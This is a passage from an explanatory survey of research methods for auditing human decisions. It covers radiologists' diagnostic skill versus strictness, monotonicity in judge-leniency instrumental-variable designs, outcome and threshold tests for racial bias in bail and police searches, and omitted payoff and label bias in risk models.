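Reed and Shah could be ranking the patients in the same order, with Shah needing less evidence for a diagnosis. Monotonicity fails because Todd, the strictest of the three, clears Ann, whom the other two diagnose.

If radiologists differed only in strictness, those who diagnose more would miss fewer cases, or at worst the same number. A lower bar for diagnosis adds patients to the diagnosed group and removes nobody. Each added patient either has pneumonia, which means one fewer missed case, or does not, which leaves the number of missed cases unchanged. So for any two radiologists with similar patients,

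−1 ≤ (difference in missed cases) / (difference in diagnoses) ≤ 0

This ratio, without its minus sign, is the share of the extra patients who have pneumonia. It is −1 between Reed and Shah because the one extra patient, Ben, is ill. It is +1 between Shah and Todd, which no shared ranking could produce. It is 0 between Reed and Todd, which is within the limits even though the two violate monotonicity, so an auditor who saw only their totals would not notice the violation. Radiologists who are equally accurate but make different mistakes would also stay within the limits over many cases. A ratio outside the limits is therefore evidence of a difference in skill.

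### Radiologists who diagnose more also miss more

Chan and colleagues used emergency department records from the US Veterans Health Administration. Their main sample has 4,663,840 chest X-rays from 104 local units between 1999 and 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so the researchers compared radiologists within the same unit and adjusted for the hour, the day of the week and the month.

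To check that this made the caseloads alike, the researchers examined 77 recorded characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist had a high diagnosis rate. Some imbalance remained, so they repeated their main analysis in 44 units where they found no significant relationship between a patient's age and which radiologist the patient got.

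The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one at a Veterans Health Administration facility within the next 10 days. This measure leaves out patients who went to another hospital and includes some whose pneumonia developed after the X-ray. The researchers estimate that 2.6% of cleared patients with no detectable pneumonia later received a diagnosis. Most cleared patients are healthy, so even this small percentage means that well over half of the recorded misses were not the radiologist's fault. But pneumonia that developed after the X-ray can't explain why radiologists who diagnose more would also miss more, because they clear fewer patients who could fall ill later.

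About a third of the X-rays were probably for other problems, such as a suspected broken rib. With those set aside, a radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients and one at the 90th in 12.3%. Miss rates varied proportionally much more, from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Radiologists with a diagnosis rate 1 percentage point higher had a miss rate 0.291 points higher on average (standard error 0.031), though this ratio should have been between −1 and 0. Taken literally, the ratio implies that −29% of the extra patients diagnosed had pneumonia, which is impossible. A researcher who used the differences in radiologists' diagnosis rates to estimate the effect of a diagnosis would wrongly conclude that antibiotics make people come back with pneumonia.

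The stricter radiologists had slightly sicker patients in the full sample. The recorded differences between patients would by themselves produce a ratio of 0.096 in that sample, but only 0.019 in the 44 balanced units. The main estimate adjusts for these differences, and it is larger in the balanced units, at 0.344. None of the 1,024 combinations of adjustments that the researchers tried brought the ratio close to zero.

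Another reason to prefer the evidence from the balanced units is that, across all the units, a diagnosis appeared to increase deaths and days in hospital, which is implausible when a diagnosis leads to treatment with antibiotics. In the balanced units, these effects were smaller, reversed in direction and statistically insignificant. Assignment was therefore probably not fully random in every unit, but the link between diagnosing more and missing more does not depend on the units where random assignment was doubtful.

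### A noisy signal and a threshold

Chan and colleagues modelled how a radiologist decides in order to measure skill and strictness separately. Each patient has a true level of illness, ν, and has pneumonia if ν is above a cutoff c. Across patients, ν follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Radiologist j sees only a noisy signal of ν, and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal is above a threshold τⱼ. Skill, αⱼ, is the correlation between the signal and the true illness, ranging from 0 for a radiologist who guesses to 1 for one who never errs.

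The threshold depends on preference as well as skill. A radiologist who considers a missed case βⱼ times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis should diagnose whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 1/(1 + βⱼ). In terms of the signal, the best threshold is

τⱼ = [c − √(1 − αⱼ²) × Φ⁻¹(βⱼ/(1 + βⱼ))] / αⱼ

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The average β was 6.71, so a typical radiologist would diagnose a patient whose chance of pneumonia was above about 13%.

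The formula explains why less skilled radiologists might diagnose more. If missed cases are much worse than unnecessary diagnoses, a radiologist who is unsure should err towards diagnosis. The table applies the model to two radiologists who share the average preference, one at the 10th percentile of skill and the other at the 90th. Each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 51 have pneumonia.

| | Less skilled (α = 0.76) | More skilled (α = 0.93) |
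|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 118 | 95 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 5 |
| Unnecessary diagnoses | 82 | 49 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses 23 more patients but still misses 10 more cases, because the extra caution makes up for only part of the difference in skill.

The records give each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate, and the model has two unknowns for each radiologist, skill (α) and preference (β). Estimating them also requires the share of all patients who have pneumonia. A radiologist who diagnosed nobody would reveal that share, just as a judge who released everyone would reveal defendants' average risk. Without such a radiologist, the observed rates put the share between 1.5% and 7.4%, and the assumed bell curves narrow it to 5.1%. Subtraction then gives the number of ill patients each radiologist caught and the number of healthy patients each diagnosed. In the model, only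 one level of skill can produce a given pair of these numbers. The radiologist's preference is the value of β that would make their threshold the best choice at that level of skill.

Many radiologists read too few X-rays for reliable individual estimates, so the researchers also assumed that skill and preference follow bell-shaped distributions after a change of scale. They found that skill (α) averaged 0.85 and that preferences (β) varied fairly little, from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th.

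The researchers then simulated giving every radiologist average skill while leaving their preferences unchanged. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39%, and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same preference instead reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. Using an earlier version of the model in their 2019 draft, Chan and colleagues estimated the shares due to skill at 44% and 83%, so the estimates are sensitive to modelling choices, but the conclusion is similar.

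### Training and uniform guidelines

A hospital system that noticed the variation in diagnosis rates might tell all its radiologists to diagnose the same share of patients. In the model, this would do more harm than good, even if the system chose the best possible share. For example, if the less skilled radiologist in the table had to match the other's 95 diagnoses, unnecessary diagnoses would fall from 82 to about 63, but missed cases would rise from 15 to about 19. If a missed case is 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, the added missed cases outweigh the unnecessary diagnoses avoided. An administrator who wrongly assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would expect the guideline to help.

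Setting a different threshold for each level of skill would help slightly. Raising the skill of the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile would help much more, because it would reduce both kinds of error. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and combine their signals would close 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis. The researchers call 35% an upper bound because two radiologists reading the same image may make the same mistake.

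None of these simulations tests an actual training programme or includes its cost. The more skilled radiologists were older, read more chest X-rays and spent longer on their reports, which suggests that practice and effort matter. If much of the difference in skill comes from effort, improving skill might mean giving radiologists more time per X-ray, which would cost money.

The model's "preference" also includes radiologists' mistakes about their own skill. A radiologist who overestimates their skill sets the threshold in the wrong place, and in the data this looks the same as caring less about missed cases. "Skill" likewise includes how well a radiologist communicates with the emergency doctor, who makes the final diagnosis. The model also reduces skill to one number, so it cannot represent a radiologist who is better than colleagues with some patients and worse with others. These objections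 affect the percentages and the choice of remedy more than the basic finding. The positive relationship between diagnoses and missed cases is visible without the model, and differences in preference alone could not produce it.

### Consequences for studies of judges' leniency

Many studies use judges' leniency and the standard instrumental-variable formula to estimate the effects of a decision, such as whether jail before trial makes people less likely to find work. Under monotonicity, the formula gives the average effect on the people whom only the more lenient judge would release. (Contraction does not need this assumption, because it uses only recorded failures.)

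Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar ones. Under monotonicity, the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus 10 more. But the lenient judge might instead release 15 people whom the strict judge would jail, and jail 5 whom the strict judge would release. If 3 of the 15 and 4 of the 5 would miss court, the lenient judge has one fewer missed hearing than the strict judge. Dividing that difference by the 10 extra releases gives an estimated risk of −10%, which is impossible. If only 1 of the 5 would miss court, the same rate as among the 15, the estimate is 20%, which is correct for both groups. Violations of monotonicity therefore bias the estimate when the people only the strict judge would release differ in risk from those only the lenient judge would release.

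*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) points out that Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist, who introduced the assumption in 1994, already recognised how demanding it was for decisions of this kind. One reason is that judges may weigh several factors differently. A judge might be harsher than a colleague on drug offences but more lenient on theft.

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, proposed a weaker condition called average monotonicity. For each defendant, the judges who would release that person must on average be at least as lenient as the judges who would not. Suppose three judges with equal caseloads release 60%, 70% and 90% of defendants. A defendant whom only the 70% judge would jail violates strict monotonicity, because the stricter 60% judge would release that person. Average monotonicity still holds, since the two judges who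 would release the defendant have an average release rate of 75%, which is above 70%. It fails for a defendant whom only the 60% judge would release. If average monotonicity holds for everyone, the standard calculation gives a weighted average of the effects in which no group has a negative weight.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe two more ways the calculation can still work. Defendants who violate even the average condition may respond to release in the same way as others who satisfy it, so the two groups cancel out. Or so few defendants may violate the condition that the error is small.

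The radiologists violate average monotonicity too. Chan and colleagues show that it can hold despite differences in skill if skill is unrelated to strictness across many radiologists, but in their data, less skilled radiologists tended to be stricter. Chan and colleagues expect the same problem wherever decisions require expertise, expertise varies, and one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan 2026) raises a broader theoretical doubt, that judges who combine evidence with their prior beliefs by the rules of probability will violate average monotonicity if their evidence is equally informative in both directions and they start without a strong presumption either way.

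### Tests for violations

Frandsen and colleagues also devised a test that needs only each judge's release rate and average outcome. Under strict monotonicity, two judges with the same release rate must release exactly the same people, so their average outcomes should be the same apart from chance. The two judges who each released 700 of 1,000 defendants, with 70 and 154 missed hearings, would fail. Average outcomes also cannot change faster than release rates, so if two judges' release rates differ by 10 percentage points, the shares of their defendants who later find work can differ by at most 10 points. The test fits a smooth curve relating judges' average outcomes to their release rates, then checks whether the outcomes lie close enough to the curve and whether the curve is ever too steep.

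Failing a test of monotonicity does not prove that monotonicity is violated, because judges may have received different kinds of cases or may affect outcomes other than through the decision, for example by attaching different conditions to release. Passing may also be weak evidence that monotonicity holds. The radiologists' ratio of 0.291 is well within the general limits for a yes-or-no outcome, −1 to 1, but outside the narrower limits of −1 to 0. The narrower limits apply because diagnosing and treating a patient can prevent a missed case but cannot create one.

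A more common check asks whether judges who are strict overall are also strict within each type of case. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) applied a version of this check to 327,560 bail cases in Philadelphia, divided into 431 groups. If monotonicity held, the most lenient of the city's eight judges should not have detained people more often than the others in any group. The data clearly violated this condition. The radiologists, however, passed similar checks. Those who diagnosed more often overall also did so in every recorded group of patients, because their mistakes depended on the hidden illness rather than on anything in the records.

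Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a test of average monotonicity. It uses differences between judges to estimate a quantity that must lie between 0% and 100%, such as the share of the extra released defendants who are under 25. An estimate outside that range means something is wrong. They expect the test to catch only gross violations.

### Judges who vote on the same case

In appeal courts, unlike bail courts, several judges vote on the same case. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad used these votes to count how often a generally lenient judge was tougher than a generally strict one. The table gives the share of cases in which this happened at least once, among cases on which the judges disagreed, and the share that violated average monotonicity.

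| Court | Judges on the panel | Cases | Strict monotonicity violated | Average monotonicity violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 11% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 9% |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 4% |

Strict monotonicity is false in these courts, but the violations would bias most estimates only slightly. In São Paulo, the cases that violated average monotonicity would have a combined weight of −0.09 in the standard calculation. If a decision raised an outcome by 30 percentage points in most cases and by 60 points in the violating cases, the estimate would be about 27 points instead of 30. For the US Supreme Court, the error would be about 0.3 points. Comparing only the most lenient and the strictest judge on each panel is even safer, because their usual order reversed in at most 4.3% of cases in any of the three courts.

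Sigstad then ran the standard tests as if each vote were a separate case, ignoring that the judges had voted on the same cases. None gave convincing evidence of the violations. The test by Frandsen and colleagues rejected when applied to all panels together, but that version relies on an extra assumption that fails in these courts. It did not reject when applied to one panel at a time. A study that passes these tests may therefore still have frequent violations.

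In *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), Sigstad calls the small biases a "green light" for continuing to use random assignment to judges. That is reasonable for courts where disagreements resemble those on the panels, but the evidence from radiologists shows that violations do not always cancel out. Appeal judges mostly disagree about how to apply the law to facts they all have. A bail judge must predict what a defendant will do, which is closer to a radiologist's task, so differences in skill could matter more.

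Judges on a panel also influence one another. Sigstad estimated from the votes of São Paulo judges who voted first that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs sitting together disagreed in only 0.6%. The violation rates apply to judges working alone only if this influence reduces the expected disagreements and the reversals by the same proportion. An experiment registered in 2026, *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs*, is designed to avoid the problem by asking Polish prosecutors to decide hypothetical cases.

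## Outcome tests for racial bias

To count a judge's mistaken rejections, an auditor must estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to look for discrimination without such an estimate. If a bank holds Black applicants to a harsher standard than white applicants, it lends only to the safest Black applicants, so its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Likewise, if a judge is harsher towards Black defendants, released Black defendants should miss fewer hearings than released white defendants. This comparison, called an outcome test, uses only accepted cases, whose outcomes are in the records.

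The direction reverses for police searches. A search reveals whether a driver was carrying contraband, so searched drivers are the accepted cases. Officers who are harsher towards Black drivers search them on weaker evidence, and those searches should find contraband less often.

The main alternative to an outcome test is a benchmark test, which compares how often each group is accepted after adjusting for recorded differences. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) points out that researchers can rarely adjust for everything that legitimately affects a decision, especially when officers react to a driver's behaviour. An outcome test uses whether the search found something, so it doesn't require a record of what the officer noticed.

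### Why comparing averages misleads

Becker's argument is about marginal cases, the people a judge was close to deciding the other way. A judge who applies the same standard to everyone accepts the same risk from the riskiest white defendant released as from the riskiest Black defendant released. But the records show the average outcome for everyone released in each group, which also depends on how many very safe people the group contains.

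Suppose that a judge can tell exactly how likely each defendant is to miss court, and hears 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| Risk of missing court | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

If the judge releases everyone with a risk of 30% or less, 80 white defendants go free and 12 of them (15%) miss court. Of the 60 Black defendants who go free, 12 (20%) miss court. An auditor who compared these averages would conclude that the judge was biased against white defendants, although the judge applied the same standard to everyone.

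Now suppose the judge becomes biased and stops releasing Black defendants with a 30% risk. Only 40 Black defendants go free and 6 miss court, so 15% of those released in each group miss court and the judge appears fair. Comparing the riskiest people released in each group gives the right answer in both cases. Their risk is 30% in both groups under the fair rule, but under the biased rule it is 20% for Black defendants and 30% for the other group.

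Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and the errors can be large. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which some drivers of each race have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, and the rest have a 75% chance if they are white and a 50% chance if they are Black. If officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance, 75% of searches of white drivers succeed, but only 50% of searches of Black drivers do.

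### Models of police searches

In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd published a model in which average search success rates are enough to test for bias. Drivers decide whether to carry contraband partly based on how likely the police are to search them. If one kind of driver carried it more often than others, officers would search that kind more, which would deter some of them. Eventually, all drivers of the same race would be equally likely to carry contraband, so the average search would be as successful as the marginal one. The economists found similar success rates for white and Black drivers and concluded that the police were not biased.

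The conclusion depends on drivers fully adjusting in this way. Gaebler and Goel (2025) note in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* that critics have found this assumption inconsistent with the evidence.

Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang proposed a different test in 2006, based on the race of the officer. If white officers search white drivers more often than Black officers do, white officers should also search Black drivers more often, unless the two groups of officers differ in racial bias. The test can therefore detect a difference in bias between groups of officers, but not a bias they all share.

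Threshold tests try to directly estimate the standard applied to each group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed one and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. In their model, an officer estimates the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold, which can differ by race. The researchers jointly estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group from the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed. When most searches succeed, the threshold is probably high if officers search few drivers, whereas a high search rate suggests that many drivers in that group are probably carrying contraband.

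Simoiu and colleagues found that infra-marginality made the ordinary outcome test misleading in the North Carolina data. But a search rate and a success rate cannot determine both a threshold and the whole distribution of risk. The result of a threshold test therefore depends partly on the shape researchers assume for that distribution, just as results from Heckman's selection model depend partly on an assumed shape. Gaebler and Goel criticise threshold tests on these grounds.

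### Marginal defendants in Miami and Philadelphia

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used the quasi-random assignment of judges to measure outcomes for marginal defendants. They applied the standard instrumental-variable formula, separately for each race, to arrests made before the defendant's case ended. Under monotonicity, this gives the average rearrest rate of the people whom only the more lenient judges would release.

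The data covered 162,836 cases in Philadelphia, where seven judges set bail full-time, and 93,417 in Miami-Dade, where 170 trial judges each covered weekend bail hearings once or twice a year. The researchers measured each judge's leniency separately for white and Black defendants, so a judge could count as lenient towards one group and strict towards the other.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimated a rearrest rate of 23.6% for marginal white defendants and 1.4% for marginal Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gave every judge equal weight, put the gap at 23.1 points. Judges therefore seem to have accepted a much higher risk of rearrest from white defendants than from Black defendants. Average rearrest rates differed in the opposite direction, with released Black defendants 1.9 points more likely to be rearrested than released white defendants. When Arnold,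 Dobbie and Yang applied the tests by Knowles and colleagues and by Anwar and Fang to the same data, they found no bias.

The gap's p-value of 0.027 implies a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 3 to 42 points. The researchers found nearly the same gap after reweighting Black defendants to resemble white defendants in their recorded characteristics, which suggests that differences in these characteristics, such as the type of charge, do not explain it. As in the New York study, biased policing would make the true gap larger than the estimate.

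The gap could come from hostility or from mistaken beliefs about risk, and Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think inaccurate stereotypes are the more likely cause. They found bias against Black defendants among both Black and white judges, and more of it among part-time and inexperienced judges, who are probably more prone to errors. They found no bias against Hispanic defendants, who, unlike Black defendants, were not noticeably over-represented among people with the highest predicted risk.

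The 1.4% figure for marginal Black defendants is surprisingly low, given that about 18% of all defendants in the data were rearrested. The Black defendants judges disagreed about seem to have been much safer than those almost every judge released. The researchers take this as a sign that judges made substantial errors in predicting Black defendants' risk.

### Judges who consider more than risk

Even a perfect measurement of marginal outcomes might not reveal whether a judge is biased. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) makes this argument about the model behind the Miami and Philadelphia study. In that model, a judge releases a defendant if the risk is no greater than the benefit the judge sees in release. That benefit can depend on race and on other characteristics that the judge sees but the auditor does not.

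Suppose a judge accepts a risk of up to 30% from defendants with young children and 20% from everyone else, whatever their race. The risks are 30% for white parents, 35% for other white defendants, 15% for Black parents and 20% for other Black defendants. The marginal white defendants are parents with a 30% risk, and the marginal Black defendants are people without children with a 20% risk. The test indicates bias against Black defendants, although the judge would treat Black and white parents with the same risk identically.

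The test can also miss bias or get its direction wrong. For example, a second judge might apply the same limits to white defendants but lower them by 5 points for Black defendants, to 25% for parents and 15% for others. If the risks are now 10% for white parents, 20% for other white defendants, 25% for Black parents and 30% for other Black defendants, the marginal white defendants have a 20% risk and the marginal Black defendants a 25% risk. The test then suggests bias against white defendants, even though the judge is harsher towards every Black defendant.

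In these examples, parenthood could be equally common in both groups. Canay and colleagues emphasise that considerations unrelated to race can invalidate the test. For example, a judge might be prejudiced against overweight people, worry more about violent crimes than minor ones, or overestimate the danger from anyone facing a serious charge.

They consider two assumptions that would make the test valid. The first is that race gives no further information about risk once we know everything the judge knows, which is unlikely after a hearing that lasts a few minutes. The second is that each judge accepts the same level of risk from all defendants of the same race, which rules out special treatment of parents and all the other considerations above.

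An auditor can partly check the second assumption. If risk is the only thing that varies among defendants of the same race, a judge who releases more of them must be releasing riskier defendants, so the marginal rearrest rate should rise with leniency. Canay and colleagues noted that the curve Arnold, Dobbie and Yang estimated was roughly flat for Black defendants and perhaps falling for white defendants. They considered this suggestive evidence against the assumption, but neither group tested it formally, and the curve for white defendants was noisy.

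### What a difference at the margin shows

Much of the dispute is about what counts as racial bias. Canay and colleagues call a judge biased against Black defendants if, for every combination of other characteristics, the judge sees less benefit in releasing a Black defendant than a white one. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang replied in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* (2020) that they had meant bias at the margin. They also issued a correction conceding that their original formal definition was "insufficiently precise".

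They objected that the critics' definition misses obvious cases. Under that definition, a judge who was biased against poor Black defendants but treated the richest 1% fairly would not count as biased. The definition would also miss a judge who set a stricter standard for everyone from a zip code where 99% of defendants were Black, out of hostility to Black people, even if living there was unrelated to risk. That judge treats Black and white people from the same zip code alike, but the policy can still be illegal discrimination under American law.

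The zip code example is a good reason not to require identical treatment for every combination of characteristics. But the judge who is lenient with parents also fails the test, and most people would describe that judge's motives differently. The marginal rates alone do not distinguish the two cases.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, explains that if marginal defendants of different races misbehave at different rates, the judge cannot be both predicting risk accurately and applying one threshold to everyone. Marginal defendants are those whose predicted risk equals the threshold. If the predictions are accurate on average, marginal defendants of both races must misbehave at that rate. This holds regardless of what information the judge uses to predict risk, even if it includes race.

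Even a judge who forgets to ask an important question will pass the test if they correctly interpret the remaining information. Hull uses "racial bias" to mean any departure from accurate prediction with a single threshold, including departures caused by hostility, stereotypes or the pursuit of other aims.

The way marginal risk changes with leniency narrows the explanations further, as Hull shows.

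| | Marginal rates are equal | Marginal rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk rises as the judge releases more people | Accurate predictions and one threshold | Accurate predictions and a different threshold for each race |
| Marginal risk does not rise | Inaccurate predictions or other aims | Inaccurate predictions or other aims |

These describe how a judge appears to behave. A judge whose mistakes and preferences happened to cancel out could look accurate and impartial.

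By this account, the gap in Miami and Philadelphia is evidence that judges were not simply predicting rearrest accurately and holding everyone to one standard. It is weaker evidence that race itself was the reason. If the curves are flat or falling, judges must have predicted inaccurately or had other aims, which would be consistent with the stereotypes that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang suspect. All of this also assumes monotonicity within each race, which Hull warns can fail when judges differ in skill. In New York, where Arnold, Dobbie and Hull allowed for such differences, the estimated curves rose.

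When Canay and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2024, they no longer claimed in the abstract that their results cast doubt on the findings about bail judges. They presented the work there mainly as guidance for future studies.

### Tests that use ordinary records

Many auditors don't have quasi-random assignment or don't know who made each decision. *A Simple Test for Prejudice in Decision Processes* proposes a prediction-based outcome test, which uses the records to find cases that were probably marginal. The auditor predicts each defendant's chance of release, then compares outcomes across groups among people who were released despite a low predicted chance. Hull describes an approach of this kind by Nicolás Grau and Damián Vergara, which an auditor could in principle use on a single judge's cases.

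The main difficulty is that judges have information the record does not show. If someone's record suggested a 50% risk but the hearing lowered the judge's estimate to 10%, the decision to release them might have been easy, and they would not be marginal. The comparison between groups could then mislead if judges had more reassuring information about one group than the other.

Gaebler and Goel's robust test needs even less data. It indicates discrimination against a group only if the group is accepted less often and its accepted members have better outcomes. Either comparison can be wrong, but Gaebler and Goel prove that under one condition the two comparisons cannot both be wrong in the same direction.

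The proof starts with a lender who does not hold a group to a higher standard than others. If the group is more creditworthy overall, it must receive loans at least as often as others, so the first sign of discrimination is absent. If it is less creditworthy, its borrowers cannot repay more often, so the second sign is absent. Both signs can therefore appear together only if the lender holds the group to a higher standard.

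The condition is that one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as risk increases. In the table of 200 defendants, the Black share rises from 29% at the lowest risk to 67% at the highest, without falling at any step. In their 2024 preprint, Gaebler and Goel give an example where the condition fails. A lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone, but can tell who will repay much more easily in one group than in the other. That group receives loans less often (38% of applicants against 50%) and repays more often (67% against 62%), so the test wrongly indicates discrimination.

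Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. This check itself has a selective labels problem, because in the lending data they could see repayment only for applicants who received loans. In simulations based on the four datasets, the test almost never identified the wrong group, while the ordinary outcome test often did.

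Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 California police agencies. For searches, the sign of discrimination is a higher search rate combined with a lower success rate. The test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. The researchers could not check their condition directly in California, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search.

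An inconclusive result does not show that a judge is unbiased. The biased judge in the table released 40% of Black defendants and 80% of white defendants, but the released defendants in both groups missed court at the same rate, so the robust test would not detect the bias. It would detect the bias if the judge released, among Black defendants, only those with a 10% risk. When groups differ greatly in average risk, the test detects only severe discrimination. It would also have been inconclusive in Miami and Philadelphia, where Black defendants were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be detained but did worse on average when released.

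### Accurate statistical discrimination

No outcome test can detect a judge who uses race to make accurate predictions and then applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose defendants who give a vague answer about where they live have a 25% risk of missing court if they are white and a 35% risk if they are Black. A judge who releases anyone with a risk up to 30% will release the white defendants who give this answer and jail the Black ones, 65% of whom would have come to court. The judge still passes even a perfect test, because the marginal risk is 30% for both races.

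Arnold, Dobbie and Hull warn that a decision-maker who passes an outcome test may still violate American anti-discrimination law. They estimate that discrimination, including the kind an outcome test can miss, explains roughly two-thirds of New York's racial gap in release rates.

A study of Texas traffic stops by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller shows how much the two standards can differ. According to Hull, state troopers there passed the marginal test, but they searched minority drivers more often and seemed to choose almost at random among drivers with similar records. If 10% of drivers in every group carry contraband and troopers search at random within each group, 10% of searches in every group will find it, however many people they search. Troopers who searched 5% of white drivers and 10% of Black drivers would therefore pass the test, although an innocent Black driver would be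 twice as likely as an innocent white driver to be searched.

Hull adds that, conversely, a judge who gave people who would behave equally well the same chance of release regardless of race would generally fail the outcome test, because the judge would have to accept more risk from marginal defendants of one race than of the other.

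## Telling mistakes from private information and different aims

A judge who fails an outcome test may be predicting risk badly or may have aims other than preventing misconduct. The same doubt arises whenever a judge departs from a risk score. Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a high score and jails one with a low score. The judge may have misjudged their risk, but the first defendant may have said something reassuring in court, or the judge may have thought that jail would do that person unusual harm. Before calling these decisions mistakes, an auditor has to account for both private information and different aims, although the records contain neither.

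### Omitted payoff bias

Kleinberg and colleagues call it omitted payoff bias when an auditor compares a decision maker with a model on only one outcome, but the decision maker also cares about others. For example, a judge might jail a man who always comes to court but has threatened a witness, and release a shoplifter who often forgets hearings. A model that predicts only missed hearings would reverse both decisions and seem to outperform the judge, even if everyone agreed the judge had chosen better.

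New York law told judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, but some may also have worried about new crimes. The researchers therefore checked whether their model would improve court attendance at the expense of public safety. Among released defendants in the riskiest 1% for missed hearings, the police arrested 62.7% for a new crime and 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery. Ranking all defendants by their risk of missing court, without changing the release rate, would reduce arrests for new crimes by 11.1% and arrests for those three violent crimes by 13.3%. Ranking them with a model trained to predict the three violent crimes would reduce arrests for those crimes by 57.3% and still outperform the judges on missed hearings. The judges therefore seem unlikely to have been sacrificing attendance for safety. The estimated reductions include imputed outcomes for people in jail, so they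 depend on selection on observables.

Judges might also have wanted to limit racial disparities. Racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would jail. The researchers then ranked defendants separately by race and ethnicity, and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the number the judges had jailed from each group. This barely reduced the model's advantage. The check accounts for judges who want to limit the number of minority defendants in jail, but not for those who want to treat equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that a similar algorithm would do worse than the judges by that second standard.

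A judge can also face constraints that a model doesn't include, such as a full jail. When Kleinberg and colleagues made the model match the city's release rate in every three-month period, its gains were similar to those without this requirement.

New York judges often set bail, so a defendant goes home only after paying. A judge might try to keep a risky defendant in jail but choose an amount the person can afford. This can't explain all the risky releases, because judges also released some very risky people without asking for money. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants released this way, 59.2% failed to appear in court.

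The records did not include jobs or family circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of other aims in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of the 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk. These judges made the recommended decision much more often than the others did. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines.

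But judges can have other reasons to follow advice. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The Philadelphia judges may likewise have changed their decisions without changing their minds about anyone's risk.

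### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

An auditor can be right about a judge's aim but measure it badly. Courts care about crime, for example, but their records contain arrests, so an auditor may use arrests as a proxy for crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for systematic differences between a proxy and the true outcome. They show that when a model learns from a biased proxy, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome.

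Suppose two people each have two past arrests. The first committed 5 offences in a neighbourhood where police make an arrest for 2 in 5 offences. The second committed 10 in a neighbourhood where they make an arrest for 1 in 5. Over the next few years, people like the first commit 5.5 offences on average and people like the second commit 8, as both groups move closer to the general average of 6. The first group will therefore average 2.2 new arrests and the second 1.6. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will correctly give the first person the higher score, although the second is likely to commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests will give them the same score, which is closer to the truth about how much they are likely to offend.

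Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take people who look identical to the simpler model. Let S be the average variance of the fuller model's predictions among such people, and C the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. If both models predict the proxy as well as their information allows, the extra information changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

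S − 2C

Extra information never does harm when there is no label bias, because C then equals S. If the labels are biased, the information helps only if C is more than half of S. In the example, C is negative because the fuller model's predictions move in the opposite direction from actual offending.

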